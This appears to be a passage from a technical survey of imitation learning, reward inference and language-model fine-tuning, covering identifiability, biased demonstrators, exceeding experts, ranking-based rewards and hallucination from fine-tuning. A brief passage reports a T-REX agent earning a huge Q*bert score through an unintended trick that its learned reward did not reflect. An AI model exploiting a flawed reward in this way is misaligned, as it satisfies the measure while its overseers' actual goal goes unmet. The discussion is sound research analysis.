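Suppose van drivers who reach a bend at 80 km/h brake only if the road feels slippery. The road is slippery 60 percent of the time, but drivers who notice this have usually slowed down before the bend, so only 25 percent of the vans that reach it at 80 are on a slippery road. A clone that copies the most common action at that speed won't brake. But the clone can't feel the road, so its own speed is no evidence that the road is dry. It makes the same mistake as the learner with the boxes.

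Bo and Ghassami instead ask what the driver would do most often if we set the van's speed to 80 whatever the road was like. Here the answer is to brake, 60 percent of the time. Their method, CausIL, can find this figure from a grip sensor of unknown accuracy and the van's earlier speed. Suppose the recordings at 80 km/h look like this:

| Earlier speed | Sensor reads "slippery" | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
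| Slower | 62% | 70% |
| Faster | 26% | 10% |

Both columns depend only on how often the road was slippery, so they rise together in a straight line. Across all recordings, at every speed, the sensor reads "slippery" 56 percent of the time. Following the line from 26 to 56 percent gives 60 percent braking. With more than two possibilities, the same calculation uses matrices.

This works only if the measurements contain enough information about the hidden cause. If the sensor gave the same readings in both rows, there would be no line to follow. The resulting policy also ignores the sensor while driving, which protects it if someone recalibrates the sensor but otherwise discards a good reading.

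Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on simulated data and on records of intensive-care patients. The records contained real vital signs but no treatments, so the researchers simulated a doctor's decisions. When the patients or the measurements changed between training and testing, CausIL matched those decisions better than cloning did. The test measured agreement with a simulated doctor, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

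### Answers the model doesn't know

Someone who writes a sample answer for a language model may look up the fact first, but the model is trained only on the question and the answer. If the answer is "She was born in Leeds" and the model has no information about her, it can still learn to answer birthplace questions by confidently naming a town. If the writers never answer "I don't know", a model that imitates them perfectly won't either. After guessing "Leeds", it may treat the guess as a fact in the next sentence.

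*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested part of this question by varying how many training answers contained facts the model didn't already know. The model learned the answers with unfamiliar facts more slowly than the others. As it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion.

Later work confirms the effect but disputes its cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they did not. Accuracy on other facts the models had already known peaked at 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the models learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the models were trained only on known facts.

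If the model were only learning a habit of answering, any unknown fact should do similar harm. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the locations of invented places. When the names sounded like real cities, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts. They conclude that a main cause is interference, in which new facts disturb similar ones already stored in the network.

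This is strong evidence against imitation as the main explanation for these errors. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only questions the model had answered correctly before training, whereas the Leeds example concerns a question it could never answer. For that kind of question, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research in which models imitated the answers they had seen in training for unknown facts. Both mechanisms may therefore produce false statements, but different ones. *PRISM* (2026) describes methods that choose training answers the model is already familiar with, or let it skip the others. These methods should reduce both problems.

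## Can a person's goals be read from behaviour?

A machine can rely on all the right cues and still fail to identify the demonstrator's goal. A woman who drives over the same bridge every day to get to work might make the same trips if she just liked the bridge. A machine that infers rewards has to tell these two goals apart, because they call for different routes once the bridge closes.

### Many rewards for one habit

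Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, as Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. A reward of zero everywhere is easy to exclude, but shaping is harder to deal with. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the best policy stays the same if we add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ gives any number we like to each state. Nobody can therefore tell from the best policy whether the reward behind it contains such bonuses.

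Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much this leaves open. They assumed that people follow the noisy rule used in maximum causal entropy inference, with λ for the amount of noise. Every reward that leads to policy π then has the form

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. It stands for how much the person expects to gain from each state onwards, which the policy doesn't reveal.

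At least two different rewards predict the choices of the commuter who took route A on 80 days in 100 and route B on the other 20. If v is zero everywhere, her reward for each turn is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it, so she turns towards A because she likes turning that way. With a different v, neither turn has any reward in itself, but what follows A is worth about 1.39 more than what follows B (if γ is close to 1).

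In the earlier town with 1,000 road segments and three turns at the end of each, a reward table has 3,000 entries. The policy has only 2,000 independent numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction must add up to 1. That leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that more recordings of the same trips can't supply them. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour also doesn't determine the reward in places the demonstrator never goes.

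### When people choose badly

So far we have assumed that we know how people turn their goals into choices. For the commuter, the calculation was

R(A) − R(B) = λ ln(80/20)

Three explanations fit her 100 trips equally well. If λ is 1, the gap is 1.39. If her choices are ten times as noisy, λ is 0.1 and the gap is 13.9. If she tends to choose the worse option, λ is −1 and the gap is −1.39, so B is the better route for her.

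Getting the amount of noise wrong does little harm. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine that assumes the wrong positive λ still ranks all policies correctly, because the error multiplies all the differences that matter by the same positive number. Under a common model of noisy choice, the inferred reward also has the right best policy if the person picks the best action more often than any other in every situation, even if her carefulness varies. These results assume unlimited data and exact knowledge of how the world works and how much the person discounts the future.

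Getting the sign wrong is much worse, since it reverses every inferred preference. Hardly anyone always chooses the worse option, but people often do in particular situations. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) cite short-sightedness and excessive optimism among the biases documented by psychologists, and also mention people operating a robot arm with unfamiliar controls. If an operator keeps pushing the joystick the wrong way, a machine that assumes she is competent will infer the wrong goal.

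### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a machine trying to infer a person's goals and mistakes together can't separate them from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which is everything that turns her wants into actions, including her skills and biases. Together these produce her policy, π = p(R). To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows π perfectly.

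A planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour π is compatible with every reward, so behaviour alone can't rule any reward out. The proof takes one line and is hard to fault. It also means the machine has no safe policy, because whatever it does, under some possible reward it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

A planner that ignores what the person wants is an absurd explanation, and scientists usually avoid absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured the simplicity of each explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Three bad explanations turn out to be very short:

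1. The person wants nothing, and π is pure habit.
2. She gets one point for doing whatever π does in each situation and zero for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. She loses one point for doing whatever π does, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations consists of a program for π plus a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward produces π. The true explanation can therefore be at most slightly shorter than these.

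If a planner p and a reward function R fit a person's behaviour, so do −R and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which both explanations are believable. Alice has a full house, Bob has been playing very confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

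This part of the argument has a weakness, because a slightly longer explanation can be much less likely. The usual preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely (2¹⁰). The result also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. If the true explanation were also the shortest in an ordinary language, a preference for simplicity could still identify it.

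They think the true explanation is much longer, because it has to specify exactly which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, how much people would pay for goods depended partly on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to separate this bias from how much each person really likes chocolate. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about what was rational. If behaviour doesn't settle these judgements, someone has to add them to the program.

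Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim as a conjecture. If the brain does represent goals, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might represent them too, though the machine would still have to work out which part of the program was the goal. Their case that inferring goals from behaviour requires outside assumptions is therefore convincing, but their case that simplicity favours the wrong answers is less so.

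People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared *normative assumptions*, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice. A machine would also need some of these assumptions to infer a person's goals.

### Watching people in different circumstances

We can test whether the commuter likes the bridge or wants to get to work by seeing what she does when the bridge stops leading to work. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if we know the policies that follow from one reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, we can usually work out the reward up to a constant. For the town, comparing the two policies gives 3,000 equations with 2,000 unknowns.

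To see how discounting helps, suppose route A is more pleasant than B by x and then leads to a result that is better by y. For a commuter with a discount factor of 0.9, A's total advantage is x + 0.9y, which equals 1.39 given the 80–20 split. Another commuter wants the same things but has a discount factor of 0.5 and takes A on 73 days in 100, so for her x + 0.5y is 0.99. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.4y = 0.4, so y is about 1 and x is about 0.5.

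One way to infer a person's reward is to compare the choices of two people who share it, or of one person in two settings. Their choices must follow a noisy rule with a known parameter λ. If the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. Choosing the settings deliberately makes the task much easier. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh found that if the machine can watch the person in any setting it chooses, the number of settings needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

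Watching a person in more environments doesn't solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce her behaviour in any number of them. The extra observations identify her reward only after someone has assumed how she makes decisions.

### Assuming a model of mistakes

Researchers can build known biases into that assumption. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, in which a demonstrator whose type of irrationality was known could be more informative than one who always chose perfectly. The example of the commuter suggests why. If she always took the faster route, she would take A every day whether it saved one minute or 20. If she occasionally takes the slower route, and we know how she makes such mistakes, they show how much the difference matters to her.

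Learning the biases from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that it was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

Most models of human error also treat the person's policy as fixed, according to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), which studies people who are still learning. A commuter in her first week in a new town may take route B just to find out how long it takes, and a system designed for people with settled habits would infer that she prefers it.

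Another common assumption is that the person's goal is one of a short list of possible goals. This makes inference much easier, but the machine can't discover a goal that isn't on the list. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes this assumption as typical of methods that model people as planners with limited abilities. Its own method instead represents a goal as a short program, which can include intermediate steps and their order.

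### Asking, or settling for good behaviour

Someone could also ask the commuter which route she prefers. If both signs of λ seem equally likely and her answers are right 90 percent of the time, one answer makes us 90 percent sure which route is better for her. Written instructions and comparisons between recorded drives can help in the same way.

But answers are also behaviour. We have to assume the 90 percent figure, because the same recordings would also fit someone whose answers were usually wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their values. Still, the assumption that people usually tell the truth about which route they prefer is much easier to defend than a full theory of how they drive.

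Many engineers don't need the true reward. If a van only has to drive as its owner does on the same roads, any reward that produces that driving is enough. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies this approach to games in which one player responds to another. The aim is to find a reward that leads to approximately the same responses, even if it isn't the player's actual reward. Even this isn't always possible, because the observed play sometimes doesn't contain enough information.

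The approach can also fail when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate show that, with the standard models, a reward may fit behaviour perfectly in one environment and still have the wrong optimal policy in another. One of the main reasons for inferring a reward was to use it in new environments, but nobody can guarantee that this will work without further restricting the possible rewards.

### The cost of a wrong model

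No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters a lot how quickly small errors in the model become large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate found in 2024 that a slightly wrong discount factor may lead to a large error in the reward, although they had supposed in their 2022 paper that the error would be small.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way, and a reward and its opposite are at a distance of 1. For the standard models, they proved that any error, however small, in the discount factor or in the machine's model of how the world responds to actions can lead to a distance of at least about 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

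A small error in the discount factor can matter when large gains and losses almost cancel out. Suppose a plan loses 985 points now and gains 1,000 points one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the plan is worth 5 points (990 − 985), so the person should accept it. With a factor of 0.98, it is worth −5 points (980 − 985), so she should refuse. A machine that is wrong about her discount factor by 0.01 can therefore draw the wrong conclusion about the reward from her choice.

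Small errors in the observed policy can distort the inferred reward even more. A commuter who takes route A on 501 days in 1,000 slightly prefers A, and one who takes it on 499 days slightly prefers route B. They behave almost identically but have opposite preferences, so the distance between their rewards is 1.

In this example, though, the commuter barely cares which route she takes, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter to her (unless she is very careless). The scale doesn't measure how strong a preference is. The results are worst cases over all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate say that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of these worst cases. The results don't show how often such large errors happen with real people.

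Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They also found a worst case, in which an arbitrarily small error in the model leads to a very large error in the reward. But to produce it they had to give the demonstrator odd biases at exactly the actions in the recordings, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they proved that

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

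The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c comes from the condition, which roughly requires that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Halving the error in the model then halves the upper limit on the error in the reward.

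Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation problem can violate the condition. They also assumed that only one reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real cases, and that two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. The bound is therefore most useful when somebody has already narrowed down the possible rewards.

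Hong and colleagues report that small errors in the model of the person did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They tested this in small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and a bias estimated from real people's demonstrations. The result is encouraging, but researchers can only measure errors in the reward when they already know the correct one. They therefore tend to test tasks with an agreed goal, where there is the least doubt about what people want.

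*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that economists, who have been inferring preferences from real choices since the 1970s, face the same problem of many rewards fitting the same behaviour. It describes a study by Gillingham and colleagues that used data on car ownership in Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that there was little record of how people behave when the tax is lower. They inferred buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to calculate what would happen under others. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A model that only copied past purchases could not have made this prediction. However, the prediction depends on an assumed model of how people choose, which the calculation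 doesn't test.

### Which parts of intent demonstrations can settle

Suppose a woman drives at 90 km/h every morning on a road with a limit of 80, and her new self-driving car has to learn from recordings of her trips. With a reasonable model of her choices, the recordings can show how she trades time against tolls or hills. If they include closed bridges and bad weather, they can also show which habits are only means to an end. These are parts of her intent that she might find hard to put into words.

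Recordings of a driver who speeds don't show whether she thinks the time saved is worth the risk or underestimates the risk. A self-driving car trained on the recordings would serve her by speeding in the first case but not in the second. Someone could show her the accident figures and see whether she slows down. If she does, she had probably underestimated the risk, though this assumes that she understood the figures and didn't slow down just because someone was watching.

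Demonstrations can also include choices that someone else has influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then conclude from their purchases that they like the products. To avoid this mistake, a machine needs an assumption about which influences are legitimate, and it can't get that assumption from the purchases.

This matters mainly if the car is supposed to drive better than she does, rather than just copy her, because it has to distinguish the habits it should keep from those it should correct.

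## Can an imitator outdo the people it copies?

Many researchers doubt that an imitator can outdo the person it learned from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" set by the quality of the demonstrations.

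In the simplest case, an imitator can't outdo the best of the people it copies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose three people answer the same questions equally often and get 50, 60 and 70 percent right. A model that gives their answers in the same proportions will get 60 percent right, because its score is the average of theirs, and an average can't be higher than the best score in it.

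An imitator can get past this ceiling in at least three ways without anyone writing a reward by hand. It can always choose the demonstrators' most common action, instead of choosing each action as often as they did. It can learn from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worse to better. Or it can learn what result followed each demonstration, and then imitate the behaviour that led to good results.

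### Averaging out errors

Suppose the people who demonstrate a 20-step task choose correctly 90 percent of the time at each step and make their mistakes independently. A policy that chooses each action as often as they do will finish without an error only 12 percent of the time. A policy that always takes their most common action will never make an error, because the right action is the most common one at every step. It outdoes every demonstrator without being told which actions are right.

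Many models have a setting called the *temperature*, τ, that adjusts the policy between these two. In the usual version, an action with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). A temperature of 1 leaves the proportions unchanged. At 0.5, the right action's probability rises from 90 to 98.8 percent, and the policy completes all 20 steps 78 percent of the time. At temperatures close to zero, the policy almost always takes the most common action.

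The right answer only has to be more common than any particular wrong one, even if it falls short of a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made up a set of facts and simulated 100 experts, who each knew only 20 percent of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. A small language model trained on the experts' writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, models in these tests did only about as well as the experts they copied.

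Errors that people share don't cancel out. Suppose a misleading sign at one of the 20 steps makes 60 percent of people take the same wrong turn. The faithful copy now succeeds about 5 percent of the time (0.9¹⁹ × 0.4), while the policy that follows the majority fails every time. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves more generally that if one wrong answer is more likely than the right one, the chance that a vote picks the right one approaches zero as the number of votes grows. At the misleading sign, one person is right 40 percent of the time, a majority vote of 11 people about 25 percent, and a majority vote of 101 about 2 percent.

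Shared errors seem to be common among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote may have scored lower partly because weak models counted equally.

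A learner could give better demonstrators more weight if it could identify them. According to *REALM* (2026), a record of who gave each answer is enough to do this, without any information about their skill. The method treats each answer as a mixture of the best answer and a random guess, and estimates how much each person guesses. People who make the same mistake don't fit this model, and the learner might treat their agreement as a sign of expertise.

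### Chess players rated 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested error averaging on human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained three models on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. A player rated 1500 should score roughly 95 percent against one rated 1000. The models learned to predict the next move from the text of the game so far, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

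At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The models were rated higher than the best players in their training data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The models' ratings come from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, so the comparison with the human players is indirect.

Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

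The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one who makes random mistakes. They found that players' moves in the same position varied less in the datasets that included stronger players. This evidence is plausible but fairly weak, since it compares only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position occurs only once. In those positions the model has only one move to learn from, so it has to average over positions it treats as similar.

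### Combining what different people know

The proof of the ceiling assumes that everybody answers every question equally often, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor each get 90 percent of questions right in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. On an exam with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each scores 60 percent. If the lawyer writes 80 percent of the legal answers in the training data and the doctor writes the rest, and the reverse holds for medical answers, a model that exactly imitates their combined answers scores 78 percent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30), even at a temperature of 1.

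Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. In their fictional world, a model could answer nearly every question correctly even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they mostly kept to what they knew. This can work even when people outside a field share the same misconception, because they write about the field less than its experts do.

They also tested questions that no single expert could answer because each required related facts from two experts. A larger model got 34 percent of these right, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule, and over 60 percent when it wrote down the intermediate fact first. So imitators can combine knowledge that no demonstrator had combined, though this was much harder for the model than averaging or selection. All the experts were programs with neatly defined areas of knowledge, unlike real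 writers.

### Long tasks with a careless demonstrator

Averaging requires enough examples of what people do at each step, which can be a problem in long tasks. Suppose a demonstrator gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and any mistake takes them off the right route for good. In a 20-step task, about one recording in seven is still on the route when the last step begins. In a 200-step task, about one in 1.3 billion is, so the recordings contain practically no information about how to finish.

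Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, prove that the number of recordings a learner needs to match what the demonstrator would achieve without mistakes can grow exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the learner knows exactly what kind of random mistakes the demonstrator makes. Foster and colleagues' more favourable result for cloning doesn't apply here because it covers only matching the demonstrator, mistakes included.

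The remedy is to ask the careless demonstrator what to do in states the learner has reached, as in DAgger. The learner always takes the action it estimates to be best, without random mistakes, so it stays on the route longer and can average the demonstrator's answers at later steps. The amount of data needed then grows much more slowly than exponentially with the number of steps.

Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a task in which a network adds 31 numbers step by step, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. They gave the teacher network a 20 percent chance of an error at each symbol and made everything after its first error random. A student trained on recordings learned nothing useful, and neither did interactive students that chose their own actions partly at random, even after more than a million interactions. Students that always took their most likely action while the teacher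 advised them reached perfect accuracy. However, the researchers had added the errors at random, and averaging can remove errors of that kind.

### Learning from a ranking

People can often tell which attempts at a task are better even if they can't do the task well themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses such rankings in a method called T-REX. The method learns a reward that is higher for better demonstrations, then uses reinforcement learning to maximize it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that makes the demonstrator seem nearly optimal, so it tends to reproduce a bad demonstrator's performance.

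A network assigns a reward to each state, and R(τ) is the total for a demonstration τ. Training minimises

L = − Σ log [ e^R(τ_j) / (e^R(τ_i) + e^R(τ_j)) ]

over all pairs in which τ_j ranks above τ_i. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct ranking. In practice, T-REX compares short pieces of the demonstrations, which gives it thousands of training pairs from a dozen recordings.

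Suppose three drives to work took 50, 40 and 30 minutes, and the owner ranks the faster ones higher. A reward of −0.5 per minute scores the 40-minute drive 5 points above the 50-minute one, so the model gives that ranking a probability of 99.3 percent. A reward of zero everywhere can explain any single demonstration, but it fits the ranking badly because it gives it a probability of only 50 percent. With the first reward, the car can look for a 20-minute route, which is faster than any drive it was shown.

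But if the faster drivers also braked later at junctions, a reward for late braking would explain the ranking just as well. A car trained on that reward would learn to brake later than any of the drivers, or not at all. The difference between the two rewards matters more the further the learner goes beyond the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, with 12 ranked demonstrations of each by a partly trained program. They hid the score on the screen so that the network couldn't simply read it. These are the true scores:

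| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games, though the figures come from the best of three training runs. In *Pong*, it learned to prefer long games without a clear winner, apparently because the poor demonstrations trended that way. It scored zero in *Hero*. It also failed with Ant, a simulated four-legged body, which travelled 7 units when the demonstrations had reached 55. Its huge score in *Q\*bert* is poor evidence that it extrapolated correctly, because the learned reward was bad at predicting the quality of play better than the demonstrations. The agent had found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, of luring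 an enemy off the edge.

With demonstrations by human novices, T-REX beat the best demonstrator in three of five games. Even with imperfect rankings of the original demonstrations by paid online workers, it beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In *Enduro*, where the workers' rankings were only 59 percent accurate, it scored almost nothing.

T-REX still needs 50 million frames of practice for each Atari game. *TROFI* (2025) uses the same ranking loss to learn from a fixed set of recordings, only some of which need a ranking. This avoids practice, but the learner can't try out its learned reward to see whether it produces good behaviour.

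### Asking for a good result

An imitator can also learn from bad demonstrations if each one is labeled with its outcome. Decision Transformer trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and the total reward that followed, π(a | s, R). Given a high R, the trained network produces the actions that usually came before such results. The π∗0.6 robot's "Advantage: positive" label works in a similar way.

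This can improve on a demonstrator who is inconsistent, because it separates the good attempts from the bad ones. The trouble is that some good results are due to luck. By Bayes' rule, the network learns

π(a | s, R) ∝ P(a | s) · P(R | s, a)

where P(a | s) is how often people took the action and P(R | s, a) is how often that result followed.

Suppose 1,000 people each have £10. One hundred keep it, and 900 spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying £100. The ticket is worth £5 on average, so keeping the money is better. About 45 of the buyers win. If we ask the policy for a result of at least £10, it imitates the 100 people who kept their money and the 45 winners, so it buys a ticket 31 percent of the time and ends up with £8.45 on average. If we ask for £100, it always buys a ticket and averages £5. More recordings won't help, because the proportions stay the same.

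Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show this failure with a similar gambling game in *You Can't Count on Luck*. Their remedy, ESPER, groups recordings by how the person acted, regardless of luck, and replaces each person's result with the group's average. In the lottery, ESPER labels every ticket buyer £5 and everyone else £10, so a policy given a target of £10 keeps the money.

ESPER forms the groups using a network that predicts what the environment will do next, and adjusts them so that they don't improve those predictions. On a scale where 1 is the best possible average result, ESPER raised performance from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The researchers chose these tasks because luck matters in them. Most earlier tests used tasks with little randomness, which hid the problem.

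Even when luck plays no part in the outcome, the recordings need to include the result we ask for. The guarantee in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) requires an almost predictable environment and recordings that cover the requested results. If the best recorded drive took 30 minutes, asking for 20 gives the network an input that was not in its training data, and nothing ensures that it will produce a faster route.

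### What takes new information

Imitation alone can make a learner more reliable than any of its demonstrators and combine what they know, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly all of them make. The ancient system that Silver and Sutton imagine would keep attributing events to spirits no matter how many people it averaged over. Zhang and colleagues say their chess results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise, and Abreu and colleagues note that their categories don't cover discovering new skills.

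Further reasoning by the same imitator doesn't seem to replace outside information. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) asked three language models 150 competition mathematics questions and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each. When the vote was wrong, the right answer was often missing from all 16. Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the result. Running programs to work out the answer corrected more errors than it introduced, probably because a program's output doesn't depend on how likely the model is to generate that answer itself.

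Discovering better behaviour usually also takes practice, such as AlphaGo Zero's games against itself. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu, Bossens and colleagues (2025) gave an imitator a bonus for visiting states that weren't in the demonstrations, and report that it outperformed its experts on Atari games and simulated bodies. People may need to supply very little of the new information. Twelve demonstrations can be ranked with at most 66 comparisons, and with that ranking and practice, T-REX scored about seven times as much in *Breakout* as the best player it learned from.

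## Imitation in the training of language models

A language model's training begins with plain imitation, on a far larger scale than any robot's. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in the same terms as driving. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy is the model. If the state is "The color of the sky", the model might add "is" and then "blue", giving the task a horizon of two steps.

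When a language model generates text, the next state is always the current text plus one token. A developer therefore knows exactly what each action does and can let the model practise without risking physical damage. But the reward is missing, since no formula measures how good a paragraph is.

*Pre-training* is behaviour cloning on a huge collection of text, mostly written by people. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues training with the same objective on a much smaller set of questions with example answers, and usually computes the loss only on the answer tokens.

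Both stages train on text that somebody else wrote, whereas in use the model continues its own. Suppose it has to work out 17 × 6 + 5 and writes "17 × 6 = 112". Worked solutions in textbooks nearly always continue from the correct 102, so they contain few examples of noticing and correcting such a mistake, and the model may just add 5 to 112. ALVINN had the same problem, and it can get worse as answers get longer, as it did in Foster and colleagues' experiment with brackets. But a model can still correct a written mistake in its next sentence, while a driver often can't undo one on the road.

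### A thousand examples

In 2023 it seemed possible that fine-tuning needed very few demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves, keeping the answers similar in style and the questions varied.

People then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new questions. They judged LIMA's answer to be at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the strongest model, in 43 percent of comparisons. The figure was 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

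Zhou and colleagues explained this with the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use with people. In further tests on a smaller model, more varied questions and better answers both helped, but more examples of the same kind might not. Similarly, robots learned more from recordings in new rooms than from extra recordings in old ones.

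But people preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of comparisons. The test also measured which answers people liked, and those may not be the correct ones. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a particular task, such as school mathematics. The specialised model got far more answers right, but on the mathematics questions the LIMA-style model won more of the preference comparisons, even with many wrong answers.

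### Copying a stronger model

Developers with small budgets had meanwhile begun using ChatGPT's answers as cheap demonstrations to train their own models. Some claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of up to 13 billion parameters and a broad collection of conversations that users had posted online.

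At first the results looked excellent. Paid raters judged about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Then the researchers tried Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers:

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers from ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

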